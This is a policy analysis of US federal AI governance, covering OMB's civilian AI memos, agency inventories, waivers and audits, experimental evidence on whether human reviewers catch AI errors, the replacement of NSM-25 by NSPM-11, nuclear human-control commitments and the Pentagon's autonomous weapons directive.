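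In 2025 agencies also put 110 uses in a new category, for AI that OMB's list presumes is high-impact but the agency decided is not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies again gave the reason that the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision, and she called the definition "extremely narrow". Friedler, the former White House adviser, said it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. A test like hers would cover far more systems, including some that hardly affect the outcome, but officials would have less room to argue that a system is exempt.

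The inventories contain less about human oversight than they used to. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to report whether a rights- or safety-impacting system could take a significant action "without direct human involvement" and whether people could opt out in favor of a human. The 2025 form has neither question. Its nine questions on risk cover testing, impact assessment, likely effects, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes, appeals and public feedback, and agencies need to answer them only for fully deployed high-impact uses. A reader of the 2025 inventory can learn that a benefits tool has an appeals process, but may not be able to tell whether anyone checks the tool's output before it takes effect.

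Agencies also left many answers blank. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. A blank doesn't prove the safeguard is missing, and agencies first published these inventories in January 2026, before the practices were due. By early December 2026, no consolidated inventory for 2026 appeared to have been published.

### The first deadline, December 1, 2024

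Most of the AI uses covered by M-24-10 didn't have to meet the memo's deadline. By December 16, OMB had given extensions of up to a year to 206 of the 227 covered uses, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Martorana described these as "select cases", though they made up about nine in ten of the covered uses.

Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for dealing with newly discovered risks and for impact assessments. OMB considered their reasons, how they would limit the risk in the meantime, and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services.

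Many of the extended systems already had some safeguards. Martorana reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, so at least 160 of the 206 had an assessment. Ways to contest the outcome or opt out were less common, and existed for nearly half of the rights-impacting uses.

The extensions would have run out by December 2025 at the latest, but in April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 and gave agencies another year to comply. A system that got an extension under Biden could therefore run until April 2026, two years after the original memo, before it had to meet a full set of minimum practices.

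### The second deadline, April 3, 2026

Agencies had to publish plans for complying with M-25-21 by the end of September 2025. FedScoop found only about 20 when it looked. Some plans added detail to OMB's rules. The National Archives, for example, said its chief AI officer would grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 3. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact AI uses and had moved four others out of deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. It listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

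Other agencies had gaps. A NASA spokesperson said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but the agency's inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished and monitoring was still in development. The State Department listed no appeals process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements.

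Some agencies stopped classifying certain systems as high-impact just as that label began to carry obligations. The Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system, and the Energy Department removed it from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may still have been sensible corrections, since sorting records or drafting emails rarely determines anything important.

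The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had posted no updated inventory when FedScoop published its findings. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days. It was also using one of the most controversial high-impact systems, Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. Without an updated inventory, the public could not check whether the app had safeguards.

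FedScoop described only one waiver, for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department classified the tool as not high-impact, which should have made a waiver unnecessary, but the department still filled in the risk fields and recorded that its chief AI officer had waived the independent review.

A waiver requires the chief AI officer's personal decision, a report to OMB and a new certification each year. A lower-ranking official can instead take a use out of the high-impact category with a written explanation. Because agencies have this easier option, waivers may not become more common, although Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, expects them to. A low number of waivers is therefore weak evidence that agencies are following the practices.

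### What auditors found

Agencies choose what to report in their inventories, so audits are a useful check. In 2023 GAO reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and told 15 to correct or complete theirs. GAO (2026) found that the Small Business Administration had published its first inventory only in March 2026. Officials couldn't explain the delay, citing poor records and staff turnover. The agency then reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general has since called for better classification and an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

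The most detailed audit is *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), by the Department of Agriculture's inspector general. The department had appointed a chief AI officer and published its strategy, compliance plan and inventory. But it had not updated its policies, written a generative AI policy or put the minimum practices in place by April 3.

The inspectors picked eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions and asked for the department's reviews of them. The department had either not done the reviews or not documented them. These eight cases can't show how common the problem was, but they were the ones that most needed review. The inspectors also found that 73 of the 82 operational uses in the 2024 inventory had started without an authorization to operate, the standard security approval for federal computer systems. They could not confirm that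 the list of 82 was complete, because it relied on staff to report their own tools.

The department agreed to all four recommendations. It planned to require OMB's impact assessment template for every AI use by the end of September 2026, almost six months after the deadline.

### An AI scribe and two chatbots at Veterans Affairs

Veterans Affairs has about half of the government's high-impact AI uses. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) counts 215 high-impact uses among the 367 in the department's 2025 inventory. One is Ambient AI Scribe, which records a patient's visit and writes notes for the clinician. The department classified it as high-impact, so the safeguards included testing before deployment and human oversight before use.

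Staff could also write clinical notes with two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which the department did not classify as high-impact. In VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, the department's leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors found 135 prompts on an internal channel where staff shared them, and 79 were clinical. These prompts show that staff used the chatbots for clinical purposes, but not what share of overall use was clinical, because staff had volunteered them.

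A mistake in a patient's notes can do the same harm whichever tool wrote it. With the chatbots, however, the department had no way to identify AI-written notes afterwards and no system for reporting safety problems they caused. A department official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only for support and that staff always make care decisions. Even if that is true, a doctor who relies on an incorrect note can make the wrong decision.

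The inspectors partly blamed the push for faster adoption. According to FedScoop, they found that leaders' wish to reduce barriers to innovation, which OMB's memo encourages, had influenced decisions about oversight. The department agreed to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chatbots and said it would write guidance on using general chatbots in clinical work.

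## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Veterans Affairs defended its chatbots by pointing out that staff always make the care decisions. Many AI rules are based on the same assumption, that a person who reviews the AI's output before a decision is made will notice if it is wrong. In experiments, people often miss errors, though the share they miss depends heavily on how easy the output is to check.

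### Green's objections

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice. The remaining seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None defined this precisely, but they suggested that a reviewer should understand the algorithm, have the power to overrule it and weigh other relevant information.

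Green's main objection is that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every output without reading it. Giving reviewers real discretion helps only if they override the algorithm in the right cases. Police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the US, by contrast, frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm can backfire by leading people to trust a recommendation that is wrong.

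Green also objects that human oversight makes poor algorithms look acceptable and shifts the blame for them. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the people who had used it, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective because they chose to put such a system into use.

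Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to explain in writing why the decision should involve an algorithm at all, and show through experiments that the planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. For federal agencies, Green suggests something like the notice-and-comment process they already use for regulations.

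He would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police. For the rest, he would divide the work between people and algorithms based on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions mostly by itself, since too much human involvement might make them worse. An unreliable one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion. In intermediate cases, people would decide alone unless tests showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

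This would be slow, and the White House already thought the lighter rules of 2024 were holding agencies back. Reviewers' mistakes also don't prove that agencies would do better without AI. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, even though people are bad at telling when to ignore it.

### Experiments on doctors, cadets and programmers

Automation bias can lead people to accept wrong advice from a machine, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. Most experiments test only whether people accept wrong advice.

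Experts also miss AI errors, though experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

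*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar problem with a chatbot. In this randomized trial, held in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. These scores cover all six cases, so the gap was probably larger on the three with planted errors.

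*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants with the least background in AI switched after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, those with a moderate background after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people rely on it more. But switching was sometimes correct, so these rates don't measure how many errors people caught.

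In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at errors more directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%. The researchers think military education may explain the gap, but they can't prove it, because they surveyed the cadets three years later than the civilians and the cadets knew more about AI to begin with.

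Both groups did far better than the radiologists. The comparison of errors used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. They had also committed to an answer before seeing any advice. Green cites evidence that this order helps, because people have already thought about the problem before they see the machine's suggestion.

The work of an AI agent is often harder to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own tests or question the agent. They found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. Of the confidence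 ratings they gave for failed attempts, 79% were four or five out of five. An agency therefore can't judge how well its reviewers catch errors by asking how confident they are.

Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a correct task came in between.

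### Selective adherence, and evidence that reviewers can help

People can also follow advice when it fits their prejudices and discount it when it doesn't, which is called selective adherence. In one experiment, people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, and the researchers found no automation bias. They did not find selective adherence in a later version with Dutch civil servants, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made the participants more cautious.

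This problem is different from automation bias. Closer checking may not solve it, because a reviewer who reads every file carefully can still accept harsh recommendations for one group and question them for another. The judges who treated Black defendants more severely at the same risk score were not deferring to the tool. An agency would notice this problem only if it compared how often its staff overrule the tool for different groups.

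Some evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Green acknowledges that they overrode many of its errors, citing *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, researchers compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. The researchers could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments but doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

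### How many errors pass a reviewer

Suppose an AI tool makes recommendations on 1,000 benefit claims and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer reads them all and catches 39% of the errors, the rate in the coding experiment. The reviewer therefore catches about 8 errors, and the other 12 or so claims are still decided wrongly.

The reviewer may also overrule the tool when it was right. If this happens in 1% of the 980 correct cases, the reviewer adds about 10 errors while removing 8, so the agency makes more wrong decisions than it would have without a reviewer.

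| Reviewer of 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong | Errors caught | Errors added | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches 39%, never overrules a correct output | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Catches 39%, overrules 1% of correct outputs | 8 | 10 | 22 |
| Catches 57%, overrules 1% of correct outputs | 11 | 10 | 19 |

More generally, let e be the tool's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if c × e is greater than f × (1 − e). This is harder when the tool is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly change. But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. An agency might reasonably accept a few more mistaken payments to avoid cutting off someone's only income.

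The 39% is only an illustration, since a benefit claim may be easier to check than code. But only one in 50 claims in the example contains an error, whereas four of the six programming tasks began with a defect. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described how this happens: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

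### Possible remedies, and what the federal rules require

The usual response to these findings is to recommend better training. M-25-21 requires agencies to train operators, but it no longer mentions automation bias. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI does call for training to counter that bias, and nearly 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed it by October 2024. Green concludes from earlier research that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and the Pakistani doctors' results are consistent with that.

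Practice with feedback may work better than general lessons about AI. In the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the next three. They resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, although some of that gain may have come from getting used to the tasks. Neither M-25-21 nor M-24-10 requires agencies to tell reviewers which errors they missed.

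Reviewers also need enough time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies that found time pressure can increase overreliance on automated advice. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to making the repair. Still, reading 1,000 claims takes 100 hours at six minutes each and about 183 hours at eleven. OMB sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, so an agency that has lost staff can keep requiring human review while giving each case less attention.

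Reviewing an AI agent's finished work may not be enough, however much time the reviewer has. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because reviewing outputs does not reliably catch errors and nobody can list every possible failure in advance. M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI, but it does not require them to have a person follow an agent's steps as it works.

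A reviewer who spots an error must also be able to act on it. M-25-21 requires human "intervention", which implies that somebody can overrule the system, but the memo doesn't specify that the person reading the output can do so. Some agencies outside the federal government require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. That may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes it easier to accept the system's output than to reject it. An agency could balance this by making reviewers justify a sample of their approvals too, since people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions.

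Green proposes testing the person and the machine together before an agency relies on them, first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the staff who will do the work. None of the policies he surveyed required this. The later M-25-21 requires testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes. An agency could reasonably include its reviewers in such a test, but it can also comply by testing the software alone. The memo also requires an official to accept the remaining risk in writing, which partly addresses Green's complaint that frontline staff take the blame. It doesn't require public approval, or evidence that the human oversight works.

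An agency could gather such evidence inexpensively by planting 50 known errors among a month's claims, counting how many its reviewers find, and correcting the ones they miss before any decision goes out. With so few errors, the measured catch rate could easily be off by 14 percentage points, but the test would still distinguish a team that catches nearly everything from one that misses half.

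## AI in military and intelligence agencies, and the nuclear decision

OMB's minimum practices do not apply to national security systems. Federal law defines these as computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, codebreaking, military command or weapons, and any others that are critical to a military or intelligence mission or hold classified information. Routine business systems such as payroll generally don't count. A Pentagon tool that screens job applicants would therefore normally come under M-25-21, while one that picks out vehicles in drone footage would not.

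The exemption partly follows an older division of responsibility. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the heads of other agencies that run national security systems, rather than OMB, responsible for protecting those systems. Secrecy is another reason. Several of the civilian safeguards depend on disclosure, and an agency can't list a covert surveillance program in a public inventory or notify a suspected spy that software has flagged him.

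Biden accepted that these agencies needed their own rules, but wanted those rules to stay close to the civilian ones. On October 24, 2024, he signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, which called for a national security counterpart to M-24-10. The White House released that counterpart, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), at the same time. Every federal use of AI had to follow either M-24-10 or the framework, so in principle the exemption left no use without rules.

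### Biden's framework of 2024

The framework banned nine uses of AI. Some of the bans added little to existing law, such as the ban on using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech or disadvantage people because of their race or religion. Others went further. Agencies could not use AI to guess a person's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone or, with narrow exceptions, to infer people's emotions.

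Four of the nine bans concerned the role of people. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status, or use it to estimate the civilian casualties of a planned strike without rigorous testing and oversight by the trained staff responsible for those estimates. They could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. They also could not remove a human in the loop from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. All nine bans applied to using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing these things, which left some doubt about whether they covered an agency that did one of them by accident.

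Agencies had to follow minimum practices for other sensitive uses, which the framework called "high-impact". These were uses in which the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create significant risks to national security, international norms, human rights, privacy or safety, among other things. OMB later adopted the term for civilian agencies but defined it differently.

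The framework also presumed that AI was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action. Uses on M-24-10's list also counted if they took place in the United States, affected US persons (a legal term that includes citizens and permanent residents) or related to immigration. Autonomous weapons stayed under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

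Most of the twelve minimum practices resembled those in M-24-10, including risk assessment, realistic testing, independent evaluation where practicable, and monitoring. Agencies had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions based on AI, and make clear who was accountable for them. They also had to train and assess operators, and develop ways to counter overreliance on AI, including automation bias. But the framework did not generally require a human in the loop for high-impact decisions, and agencies could decide how much oversight was "appropriate" for each use.

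The framework gave people outside the government less protection than M-24-10 did. An intelligence agency using software to identify suspected terrorists had to test it, train the analysts who used it and make someone answerable for the result. But if the software wrongly flagged a traveler, the framework did not require the agency to tell the traveler that AI was involved or to offer a human review. Only service members, federal employees and people with federal job offers got those safeguards. For everyone else, the framework relied on people inside the government to catch problems. Agencies had to give operators a protected way to report unsafe or prohibited uses and update whistleblower protections as appropriate, and civil liberties officers had to report on their agency's AI at least once a year.

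Chief AI officers could waive a practice for up to a year at a time, after consulting civil liberties officers or other relevant officials. The grounds were similar to OMB's, but also included "exceptionally grave damage to national security". The officer had to tell the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days, whereas OMB allows 30 days for a report. The Pentagon and the intelligence community also had to publish their total number of waivers each year. The framework had no procedure for waiving the nine bans.

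Agencies had to start following the practices by about April 22, 2025, three months after Biden left office. Trump kept NSM-25 in place for more than a year after that, so his appointees were responsible for carrying out most of it.

### NSPM-11 and its four pillars

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework, and set out four policy pillars:

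- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to AI and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** agencies must draw on commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. They may customize it or build their own where a commercial product won't do.
- **Assurance:** AI must be tested and "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". No company may be able to disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval.
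- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

The memo defines controllability as the ability to monitor how a system runs and what it produces, and to correct it when necessary. This is operator control, which requires neither a person's approval of each output nor correction by a set time. In the traveler's case, the agency could arguably comply by tracking how often the software was wrong and retraining it every few months, without anyone checking the traveler's name before border officers saw it.

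Steerability means being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives people have chosen. For instance, a developer might train a model that drafts intelligence reports to stick to the sources an analyst supplies. A steerable system can still be hard to control. If it follows instructions closely but keeps no record of what it does, its operators may not notice when it needs correcting. The other two terms concern performance. A reliable system works as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps working under a variety of conditions, including some outside its intended use.

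The accountability pillar is narrower than its name suggests. Commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met", but those obligations are only the ones in the same paragraph, which cover speech, ideological bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. The clause does not clearly apply if software misidentifies a farmer's truck abroad as a missile launcher and a commander orders a strike on it. The commander would still be accountable under the law of war and ordinary military discipline, as before the memo.

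NSPM-11 left most of the detail to a later policy. It gave OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue that policy for governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The policy should "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which Trump signed a week later, requires agencies that own or operate these systems to comply with the committee's directives.

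A policy that followed M-25-21 closely would bring back a high-impact category, impact assessments, waivers and some form of human oversight, but not the list of banned uses, because M-25-21 has no such list.

### The Biden and Trump texts compared

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine, including AI that makes final immigration decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
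| High-impact uses | Defined, with a list of presumed cases | No such category |
| Testing | Realistic tests before use; independent evaluation where practicable | Testing required; standard methods due within 120 days |
| Human oversight | "Appropriate" oversight of AI-based decisions | Ability to monitor a system and correct it |
| Accountability | Agency policies must cover developers, operators and users | Commanders and agency heads answer for the obligations on speech, surveillance and civil liberties |
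| Overreliance on AI | Training and other processes to counter it | A curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations |
| Waivers | For minimum practices, up to a year at a time | Only for contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy |
| Inventory | High-impact uses, yearly, to the national security adviser | Left to the governance policy |
| Staff who report misuse | Reporting channels and whistleblower protections | No provision |
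| International law | Explicit duty to comply | "Applicable laws" |
| Nuclear decisions | Human in the loop | No provision |
| Publication | Framework and waiver totals public | No requirement to publish the governance policy |

The framework also required military uses of AI to follow the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which calls for training against automation bias. The United States announced that declaration, and NSPM-11 neither withdraws the country from it nor directs agencies to follow it.

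### What is public since September 2026

The governance policy and a classified annex to NSPM-11 were due on September 3, 2026. By early December, there was no public sign of either. Officials may still have met the deadline, since they could have kept the policy internal and the government has no duty to announce a classified annex. Biden's memo also had a classified annex, but the memo required the framework to be public as far as feasible.

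Trump rescinded NSM-25 immediately but gave officials three months to write the replacement. Even if they finished on time, agencies spent the summer of 2026 without government-wide minimum practices for AI in national security systems. Agencies still had statutes, the law of war and their own departments' policies, which the memo directed them to revise once the new guidance came out.

### Whether Trump removed guardrails

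The White House defended the change in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, blaming NSM-25 for burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" and making them dependent on single vendors. The complaint about ideology has some basis in the 2024 framework, which told chief AI officers to "promote equity and inclusion" in how their agencies governed AI. The complaint about vendors is harder to reconcile with NSM-25, which sought changes to purchasing rules so that the government would have "access to a wide range of AI systems" in a competitive market. Agencies may still have come to depend on single vendors despite that aim.

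The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memo, NSPM-11, pays "lip service" to civil liberties without telling agencies how to protect them. EPIC also objects to the memo's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too. The memo cannot take those rights away, but an analyst who follows its wording might take less care with a permanent resident's data.

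*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, who held a senior Pentagon post under Biden and co-wrote the aircraft identification study on automation bias. Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" in the memo. His main point is that it keeps people responsible for military AI through the chain of command, an approach that experts from both parties have long supported. He is less sure that the administration will carry it out. In his view, the memo's central problem is credibility, because the White House has acted as though executive power had no limits.

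The texts support Horowitz on the chain of command. NSM-25 also required military AI to operate "within a responsible human chain of command and control", and both presidents required testing. The texts support EPIC on the safeguards an agency must have in place before it uses AI, because no public document replaces most of the nine bans, the list of high-impact uses or the twelve practices. A governance policy modeled on M-25-21 would answer part of EPIC's criticism, and Horowitz's description would then fit the detailed rules as well as the principle. If the policy is weak or does not exist, agencies have lost most of the procedure, though the principle remains.

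Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, is more favorable. He takes the memo's standard to mean that a system is tested before deployment, monitored while it runs and "severable the moment it goes wrong". That would give operators strong control, but the memo's text requires only corrective action "as needed". Nguyen also points out that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The memo orders work on verification, including standard testing methods and, if Congress provides the money, a test range.

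Other readers disagree about whether policy has become more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a "decisive shift in posture" from careful governance to fast adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the administration becoming more careful, and cites the memo's testing requirement and its ban on unlawful surveillance. Klare is comparing the memo with Trump's 2025 directives, which put far more weight on removing barriers. Biden's framework already required testing and had more restrictions than the memo.

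### Human control of nuclear weapons

The commitment to keep people involved in nuclear decisions is older than NSM-25. The Pentagon promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Two years later the framework used almost the same words, but as a ban that agencies had to obey.

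In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this "a valuable first step" and adds that much work remains. The leaders made a political statement, not a treaty, and set up no way to check whether either side kept to it.

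The following month, Congress used the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 to make it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy statement includes no penalty or enforcement procedure.

Neither NSPM-11 nor the White House fact sheet about it mentions nuclear weapons, so the framework's ban appears to have lapsed without a public replacement when Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its guidance. The rescission does not permit AI to launch a nuclear weapon, because only the president can authorize a launch, and NSPM-11 did not withdraw the Nuclear Posture Review, the statement with Xi or the policy in the defense act. But agencies no longer have the framework's explicit rule about the steps before and after the president's decision.

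The commitments differ on those steps. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and reports incoming missiles. That report could be critical to informing the president, so under the 2022 and 2024 wording a person would have to be in the loop before it went further. The statement with Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would not rule out a fully automatic warning.

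Even the broader wording guarantees only that a person takes part. An officer with a few minutes to assess a warning might accept a false one because of automation bias, especially if the system had been accurate for years.

Some members of Congress want a firmer rule. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the next defense authorization act that would keep AI out of any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft would bind the military by statute, but like the statement with Xi, it covers only the decision, not the information that leads to it. It also would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.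 The House committee's version was less specific about military AI and deferred more to the Pentagon. Liang wrote that summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass Congress.

For now, the Pentagon is putting most of its AI effort into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" to these, but that work was continuing on protecting nuclear command and communications networks against cyberattack. AI used for this has no part in the decision to launch, but it could interfere with the president's order if it wrongly blocked a genuine message. The 2024 rule on "executing" decisions arguably covered that risk, but the Senate draft does not.

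## Human judgment in autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rule for conventional weapons is looser than its nuclear commitment. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows a weapon to find and attack a target that no person has seen. People must set the terms of the attack beforehand. Unless the weapon is exempt, senior officials must also approve it twice before the armed forces can use it.

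### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, after someone switches it on, choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that can attack without a person's approval but that a person can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". One example would be a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor halts it.

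A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can still perform tasks itself, such as tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and homing in. Some missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous. Their crews must follow procedures that maximize the chance that the missile's sensor will detect only the selected targets when it switches on.

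A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class or model of tank. The distinction can be hard to apply in battle. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may, the software has to determine which tanks belonged to the original group.

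The label also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. According to Just Security, the Altius drone made by the defense company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Two drones of the same model could therefore fall into different categories because of their software settings and their crews' orders.

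### Why the standard is not a human-in-the-loop rule

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The US mission to the United Nations said in a 2016 statement that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

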